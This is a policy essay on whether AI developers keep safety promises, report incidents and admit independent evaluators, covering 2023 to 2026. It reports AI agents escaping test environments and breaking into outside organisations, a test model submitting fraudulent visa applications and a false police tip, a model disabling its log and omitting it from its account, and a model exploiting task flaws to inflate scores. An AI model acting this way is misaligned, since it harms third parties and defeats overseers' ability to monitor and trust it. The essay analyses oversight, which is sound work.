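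INPO could wait two years between inspections because a plant's basic design stayed the same for decades, but a developer may replace its leading AI model several times in two years. Insurers could base a plant's premiums on its INPO grade, but they know too little about AI accidents to set developers' premiums in the same way. The largest developers may also be rich enough to do without insurance, so the threat of losing it would have less effect on them.

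Confidential reporting would be harder to copy too. NASA can hide one pilot's identity among hundreds of thousands, but perhaps a dozen people know about the 6 runs, so their employer could guess which of them made the report. Immunity from fines would not protect an employee from losing a job or a promotion. A neutral collector would therefore help most with faults that many people have seen at several developers.

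AI has one advantage over aviation. Investigators can't fly a crashed plane again, but they can rerun an AI model thousands of times if the developer has kept an exact copy. They would still need to know which test to repeat. A plane crash gives investigators a place to start, but a model that quietly switches off a log may cause no visible harm for months, and by then the developer may have deleted the version that did it.

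## Have AI developers kept their promises to governments?

AI developers have a much shorter history with governments than airlines or nuclear companies do, but they have been making formal promises since 2023. Few of those promises came with a penalty for breaking them, so the developers' record of keeping them shows how they behave when an overseer has little to rely on except the relationship.

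### The first commitments to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with governments, report publicly on what their models could do, and protect the models' weights, the files needed to copy a model.

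Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept their commitments by the end of 2024. They turned the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76 percent of the answers, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

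The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came top with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. Companies did worst on guarding model weights, with an average of 17 percent in the paper's summary and 23 percent in its detailed table. (The difference is Palantir, which gets no marks in one place and full marks in the other.) Some of the other results matter more to an overseer:

| What the company's documents showed | Companies out of 16 |
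|---|---|
| It describes its models' capabilities | 16 |
| It has outsiders attack its models to look for faults | 8 |
| It publishes safety evaluations | 5 |
| Its testing covers all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
| It shares non-public information about risks with the government | 2 |

Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared private information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

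A company that said nothing scored zero, even if it had kept its promise. Apart from the commitment to public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish what they did, and a company that guards its model weights well has good reason not to describe how. Other scores are probably too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them don't make models that produce either. The researchers also had to accept the companies' documents as accurate. The 53 percent therefore measures how much the companies told the public, and the share of promises they kept could be higher or lower.

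The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' usual practices already fit the promises better. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments and no penalties for breaking them, so companies risked almost nothing by doing little.

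### Seoul, late reports and rewritten rules

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a second set of promises. Many had signed the first set, but the group also included Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level.

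About ten of the 16 companies met the deadline in some form. Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft, which covered models it hadn't begun to develop. It promised a final version within three months but took six.

The companies had also promised to be open about how they tested their models, and several fell short. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI published no such report for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report about six weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, but Google faced no penalty beyond bad publicity.

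The explanations may have been sincere. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then available, so there was a precedent for leaving out less powerful ones. But the developer decides whether to call a model "experimental" or "frontier", and so decides what counts as breaking its promise. That makes it hard for an overseer to punish a broken promise.

Developers have also rewritten their safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that would let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would announce any such change publicly. In May, Anthropic narrowed a stricter security standard to exclude some threats from its own staff, about a week before launching its first model under that standard. In February 2026, it dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't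 guarantee adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would help nobody while its rivals carried on, and promised regular public reports on risk instead.

The cartel members in Rotemberg and Saloner's model do something similar in a boom, agreeing on a lower price because they know they would cheat on the old one. A developer that openly weakens a promise is at least honest about what it will do. But these developers changed their terms without needing any government's consent, whereas all the cartel's members have to accept the new price.

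California's SB 53 has made such changes a little harder. Since January 2026, large developers have had to follow their own frameworks. They can still weaken them, but they must publish their reasons within 30 days of making a significant change. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied because the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

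### Who reported the escapes of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers revealed that their AI agents had left test environments and got into other organisations' computers. The table combines accounts from *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (The Next Web, 2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and OpenAI's own account (2026).

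| Date | Who reported | To whom | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | The public | Its models had broken into Hugging Face |
| By early August | Anthropic | The public | Its Claude model had attacked three organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular, a private testing firm | OpenAI | OpenAI's models had got into a real website during one of Irregular's tests |
| 3 August | Britain's AI Security Institute | OpenAI | Models had exceeded the limits of one of the institute's tests 19 times, twice with an OpenAI model |
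| 4 August | OpenAI | The public | The two incidents above |
| Early August | Meta | The public | A testing incident of its own |
| Early September | Anthropic | The public | A fourth case of unauthorised access |

OpenAI publicly disclosed the two August incidents within a week of first hearing about either. The British institute noticed the problem on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour, but didn't tell OpenAI until six days later. A government might well have complained if a developer had taken that long to report a similar incident.

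These disclosures are only weak evidence that a developer would report the 6 bad runs, which have no victim outside the company. The victim of a break-in may notice it and trace it to the developer, so even a self-interested developer has good reason to confess first. If such a developer would disclose a break-in nine times out of ten, one disclosure raises an overseer's probability that a developer is committed to honesty from 0.5 to only 0.53.

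OpenAI told the public less about the decisions that came before the break-in. In late August, it published a technical report on the break-in, which showed that the company had failed to act on several warning signs, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). But a newspaper, not OpenAI, revealed a month later that two employees had warned top executives months before. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation based on internal emails, says executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems people report.

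The warnings are much more like the 6 runs than the break-in is. They could have delayed a launch, only insiders knew about them, and the warnings became public because somebody let a reporter see the emails.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day the emails became public, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

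The accord set out four layers of control but no dates for them. The companies agreed to dates on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement.

| Promise in the accord | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from getting into other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
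| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, creates no legal duties and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

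No court can enforce the accord, so it is a relational contract. Its main benefit to developers, and so the largest part of their relationship value *v*, is continued freedom from binding federal rules. The closest it comes to a threat is the statement that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The chance of discovery, *p*, is probably low, because the developer hires the auditor and the auditor reports to a committee of the developer's own board. None of the four layers requires anyone to pass those findings on to the government. Officials may learn something through a separate order Trump signed in June, which lets developers give security agencies early access to their most capable hacking models. But this too is voluntary, and the agencies can't block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

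A new law would also punish all six companies, whichever of them broke its word. This gives each company a reason to monitor the others, as the nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island, but an honest company could also lose its freedom because of another company's scandal. Suppose each of the other five has a 5 percent chance per launch of causing a scandal that leads to a law. The chance that no law follows is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, so a patient developer's δ falls from 0.9 to 0.70. With *v* = 10 and *p* = 0.2, the largest gain from concealment it would resist falls from 18 to 4.6.

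The government can also use its existing powers to punish a single company. Andrew Ferguson, who helps run the accord, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive consumers. The commission might have a case if a developer falsely advertised that it had passed an independent audit.

Export controls can hurt much more. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop exporting its newest models to any country or providing them to foreign nationals. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China or Russia could obtain the models. The order took the models offline. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration says Anthropic had at first insisted there was no real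 issue, while a source close to the company says it had already cut off the foreign customer that first worried officials, without needing a threat.

So the government can make a developer's *v* very large. But a punishment makes developers honest only if it's more likely to follow a lie than an honest report, and Anthropic has reason to doubt that. In February 2026, it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) describes a later securities filing in which the company warned investors that its public statements on AI policy could lead to selective investigations, licensing restrictions or visa problems for its staff. A developer that expects such treatment whatever it reports has less goodwill to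 protect by being honest.

### The first test of the accord

The accord's first test came within two weeks. In late September, Anthropic found that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Another false submission, a tip about a murder, had gone to Philadelphia police. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and published an account the next day. It also told the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees the accord.

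The department hadn't processed any of the applications and might never have traced them to Anthropic. This disclosure is therefore better evidence of honesty than the reports of break-ins, although someone at the company could have leaked the story.

The task force responded by publicly calling the model's conduct "unauthorized and fraudulent" and telling Anthropic to help anyone affected. It said that reporting such incidents was "not optional" for any AI company and that it wouldn't tolerate delays. But it didn't set a deadline or say what would happen to a company that failed to report. Anthropic took roughly one to two weeks to report. That would probably meet California's 15-day deadline for the incidents its law covers, but not the 72-hour deadline New York will impose.

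The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to The Next Web's *Trump's AI task force starts work* (2026). One of its leaders, Emil Michael, will set up a system for developers to warn the government about breaches. The task force has until about 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. Anthropic has changed how it runs its tests. No American agency has announced a penalty for the visa applications.

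### Europe's response

The European Commission had said it would try dialogue first. In October 2026, its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's break-ins. The two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

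On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. According to The Next Web, the EU AI Act's exemption for research is a legal obstacle. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly, but some lawyers doubt that the law covers this.

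### What the next developer will learn

A developer deciding whether to report an incident will look at what happened to those that did. Anthropic received a public rebuke, and both it and OpenAI may face fines of up to 3 percent of annual sales. OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced model and cancelled the release of another, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese account of the New York Times investigation. None of the governments has announced a reward for reporting, such as a lighter penalty or a faster review.

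The Commission would be punishing poor risk assessment, not honesty, but a developer that would have escaped punishment by staying silent may not care about the distinction. In the earlier example, a developer with $10 billion in revenue expected a fine of only $60 million from the EU if it stayed silent. If it were purely self-interested, it would report only if the fine after reporting were below $60 million, or if being caught hiding something would harm it much more than the fine itself.

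No government has yet punished a developer for hiding an incident, so nobody can say whether the companies that reported incidents did better or worse than they would have by keeping quiet. If the Commission does fine OpenAI or Anthropic, it could state how much it reduced the fine because the company came forward. In its current warning, the task force threatens developers that report late but offers nothing to those that report promptly. It could announce a lighter response to incidents reported within a few days.

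### Incident reports required by law

Since January 2026, California has required AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office keeps the reports confidential, so the public knows almost nothing about them. It will publish its first summary in 2027, combining the details so that readers can't identify the developers.

California's law may not cover most of the incidents of 2026. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test like the one that produced the 6 runs. A model that breaks into three companies without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer seems to fall outside both definitions. If so, the developers revealed some of the year's most serious known incidents even though the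 law didn't require it.

A short list in the first summary could therefore mean that few incidents met the definition, or that developers failed to report some that did. Officials can tell which only by comparing the confidential reports with what they learn elsewhere. If a newspaper reveals an incident that clearly meets the definition and the office has no report of it, the Attorney General has a reason to investigate, unlike in the case of the 6 runs.

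## How independent are the outside evaluators that AI developers admit?

California's Attorney General has no reason to ask about the 6 runs, but an outside evaluator working at the company might come across them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its internal models, records and staff. The developer still decides who comes in, what they see and whether they come back. An evaluator that found the 6 runs and hoped to be invited back would have to decide how bluntly to describe them.

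### From scattered tests to a desk in the office

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But in 2024, the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research tested GPT-4o after OpenAI had released a version that produced only text, according to the *GPT-4o system card*. OpenAI reported in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had given evaluators both early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. Since GPT-5, METR and Apollo have been able to read records of a model's reasoning during tests, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

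Evaluators still often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before the public gets it. Testing the final version also gives little evidence of whether the company's monitoring works or how its staff respond to a warning. The Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught it.

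For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies approved which non-public facts the public report could include.

The pledges came after details of the break-in alarmed many people in the field. In an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such access is meant to let evaluators observe models during training, follow decisions about them, talk directly to employees and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

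### What the agreements allow

By then, METR had been working at Anthropic for about a month. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

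METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate worry. METR had negotiated the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

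On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help to monitor training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

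The table compares three of the assessments.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can keep out of the public report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, and employees' statements that it won't confirm | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |
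| What the evaluator can tell readers about the limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions, and what it couldn't assess | What access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

The developer also has a large say in what evaluators test. A week and a half after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the evaluator publishes them. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that it and OpenAI have agreed on, but it can't examine another run.

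One of the claims Apollo will try to confirm or refute is that strong tests don't lead models to undermine their developers' controls. The 6 runs would be evidence against that claim. But OpenAI has promised access to "selected" models and relevant test results, so Apollo would find the runs only if they were in the selection or somebody told it to ask for them.

If Transluce found the 6 runs in a model that OpenAI used only internally, it couldn't publish them. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Evaluators can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is part of the organisation that Transluce is assessing, and the complete findings don't have to go to any government.

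### When the company won't confirm a finding

Suppose a member of the safety team mentions the 6 runs to someone from Apollo. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

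A company's refusal to confirm a statement is a weaker warning if the company often refuses to confirm harmless statements too. Suppose a quarter of the statements submitted for confirmation are damaging, and the company declines 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the harmless ones. A declined statement then has a 57 percent chance of being damaging. If the company instead declines half of the harmless ones, on grounds of secrecy or imprecise wording, the chance falls to 35 percent. A company with something to hide could therefore protect itself by refusing often. Redactions can be ambiguous in the same way. Apollo's agreement forbids OpenAI to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but a reader who sees only a black bar can't tell why it is there.

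NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has approved a list of staff who can talk to Apollo, one of its outside evaluators. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation. That is a serious defect, because a frightened employee is one of the few people likely to reveal a hidden result. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

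By these standards OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Tomek Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise". He was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators of the Hugging Face break-in until the company fired him, so he may be bitter, but he knows better than most what the investigators needed. Mowshowitz agrees that the agreements fall short but welcomes them because OpenAI signed voluntarily and the partners are credible.

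OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It also said evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Starting with limited access is sensible when neither side knows whether the other will protect its secrets. But it makes deeper access a reward that OpenAI can later give to the evaluators it chooses.

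### Hoping for another invitation

METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies they assess, beyond free use of AI models and, in Transluce's case, computing power, equipment and desks. They therefore don't have the fees that tempt a commercial auditor to favor a client, but they still depend on those companies for access. An evaluation group needs access to do its work, attract researchers and persuade donors that it matters.

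The condition that keeps an auditor honest also applies to an evaluator, with future access in place of future fees. Suppose an evaluator depends equally on two developers for access, and a blunt report would make one of them 30 percentage points more likely to shut it out. Being blunt would then reduce its expected access by 15 percent. If getting caught softening a report would end all its access, it has a selfish reason to be blunt only when the chance of getting caught is at least 15 percent. At a 5 percent chance, it would stay blunt only if a blunt report made exclusion at most 10 points more likely.

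Five percent may be too high, because an evaluator can usually soften a report without lying. An evaluator could write that the model "switched off its log in 6 of 200 runs and omitted this from its account of the work", or that it "showed rare anomalies in a highly artificial test". Some of the developer's staff would sincerely prefer the milder version. When most of the evidence is confidential, few outsiders could show that the evaluator knew this version was misleading.

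Reports can become more lenient even if every evaluator is honest, because some evaluators read ambiguous evidence more charitably than others and a developer can renew the charitable ones more often. If half of the evaluators are charitable at the start, and the developer renews 90 percent of them each time but only 60 percent of the others, then 88 percent of the remaining evaluators will be charitable after five renewals. This calculation leaves out newcomers and assumes that no evaluator changes its mind.

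Publicity makes it harder for OpenAI to drop Transluce over a critical report. The two have agreed that they intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, and Transluce has announced the plan. If a critical report comes out this winter and the fuller assessment never happens, people will suspect that the criticism was the reason. OpenAI could instead narrow the next assessment, since the two haven't settled the details, but Transluce has promised to list what it asked for and didn't get in the pilot, and it could do the same for the next one.

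METR's conduct so far is mildly encouraging. It published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its assessment of Anthropic's research. METR agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator that cared only about being invited back could have left that out. Still, the disagreement didn't delay a launch, so it tested METR's independence much less than the 6 runs would. OpenAI signed with METR eleven days later, but this shows little because a developer has no reason to resent criticism of its rival. Whether Anthropic lets METR back in on equally good terms will be more revealing.

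Accenture has a more familiar conflict, since Anthropic pays it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, which will include attacking Anthropic's models and testing their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better than paying the evaluator itself, but that neither exists yet.

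Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would amount to about $200 million a year, or 0.3 percent of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, and a scandal would hurt it far more than that loss. Faculty, the Accenture business that will lead the work, may depend on the contract much more than Accenture as a whole does, as Andersen's Houston office did on Enron.

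### What the evaluators' own standard misses

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 for independent evaluations. The company must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. One checklist item is whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot.

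In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard is full of loopholes. The employment question on its checklist covers only current jobs, so the answer was "No" even though one member of METR's team at Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. Bak-Coleman also points to an evaluator who had recently left OpenAI when they contributed to a METR report that covered the company. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

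AEF-1 doesn't bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator either. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let the assessment continue. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

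Bak-Coleman thinks the standard can't help at all with evaluators' interest in future access. He gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who writes a glowing report because he worries that he'll otherwise never be hired or asked back. No question on the checklist would reveal this motive, and it is hard to think of one that would. An evaluator can disclose a shareholding, but disclosing a hope of being asked back would give readers no information, because every evaluator who works by the developer's consent has that hope.

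In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman also objects to where the evaluators' funding comes from. He traces how wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support many of the evaluation groups, and how staff move between the companies, charities and evaluation groups. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that inspected those companies, and he doubts that putting a charity in between would reassure them.

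The shared funding is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show which way the reports lean. Much of this money comes from donors who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. A group that relies on them might exaggerate a danger to keep their interest, or play one down to protect the donors' investments. Bak-Coleman maps the connections but doesn't identify a finding that an evaluator changed to please a funder, so he has documented conflicts of interest, not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. But he thinks independence depends partly on whether a reasonable outsider would trust the evaluator, and the public may not care which way the bias runs.

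Evaluators respond to doubts about their independence mainly by being open. The job talks at Anthropic are known because METR disclosed them. METR's conflict policy requires staff to record every potential conflict and how the person concerned contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would trust the assessment materially less. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

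These safeguards put the evaluators ahead of many commercial auditors. But readers still have to guess how much a disclosed conflict mattered, and METR itself decides whether it passes its own test. The forum could adopt Bak-Coleman's easiest suggestion, asking about the past few years and about pending job offers, by adding a few lines. A strict ban on recent employees would be much harder to adopt, because so many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

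### Getting from access to evidence

Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest could spend months inside a developer and learn little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that promised access produces useful results. METR's test of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI describes in its guidance for evaluators, shows the difference between access and evidence. The model at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that it had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in them, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator with the same access but no time for the review would have been left with the 13-hour estimate.

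An evaluator that relies on the developer for computing power could also miss a dangerous ability because its allowance ran out. In hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

The 6 runs show the same problem on a small scale. A model that switches off its log 3 percent of the time has a 54 percent chance of leaving it on throughout 20 runs, but only a 5 percent chance throughout 100. An evaluator that ran the test 20 times and saw nothing could truthfully report a clean result, and readers could not tell how little it meant unless the report gave the number of runs.

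OpenAI's guidance would help here because it recommends that evaluators state exactly what claim they tested, on which version of the system and with what budget, and how they checked for misleading results. But it leaves open how outsiders should test whether a model is inclined to misbehave, which is what the log test concerns.

A developer can still ignore a full and honest report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. OpenAI's executives heard warnings from their own employees before the break-in and continued testing. An outsider's warning is harder to ignore if the public will eventually read it, which is another reason the limits on publication matter.

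### Taking the choice away from the developer

Pooled funding, which Anthropic says it would prefer, would resolve the concern about Accenture's fee. It would do much less for METR and Transluce, which work without a fee. It might free them from donors with stakes in AI companies, but they would still need the developer to give them access. The Gujarat experiment can't show whether changing the source of money would be enough, because other changes were made at the same time.

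Money may not be the scarcest resource. Anthropic's planned $200 million a year is about twice the 2010 budget of INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, unadjusted for inflation.

The body that holds the pool should therefore also choose the evaluators. It could appoint each one to a developer for three years, with the developer unable to end the appointment early or influence the next one. A blunt report would then no longer affect the evaluator's chances of returning, and even the smallest chance of exposure would be enough to make honesty the better choice. Italy's auditors were strictest when they were in a similar position. Because so few groups are qualified, an evaluator might still hope for a job at the company or worry about its reputation with the next developer it evaluates.

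Guaranteeing evaluators access requires a law, because a developer that admits them voluntarily can stop. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It lets the European Commission obtain access to models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. It is less clear whether those experts could get access during a training run, because the act has an exemption for research. Employees may also speak less freely to someone a regulator has sent. The US nuclear industry's own safety body, INPO, kept its reports confidential for a similar reason, but it needed the regulator's power at the Peach Bottom plant.

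Until such a law exists, labeling evaluations by the level of assurance they provide would at least stop people from reading too much into a pilot. Brundage and colleagues designed their four levels of assurance for audits, but an embedded evaluator could use them too. A six-week evaluation with selected tests and a staff list that the company approved can't rule out deliberate deception, so the evaluators shouldn't claim either of the two higher levels, however good they are. A developer would then find it harder to advertise a short visit as proof that nothing is wrong.

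The auditor of auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose could read embedded evaluators' unredacted reports, compare them with the published versions, and say whether the redactions had changed the message. In METR's case, it could have told readers whether the hidden evidence supported an estimate of about two, without revealing any of that evidence to Anthropic's rivals. It could also check how often a company refused to confirm what its employees had said, and how many of those statements turned out to be true.
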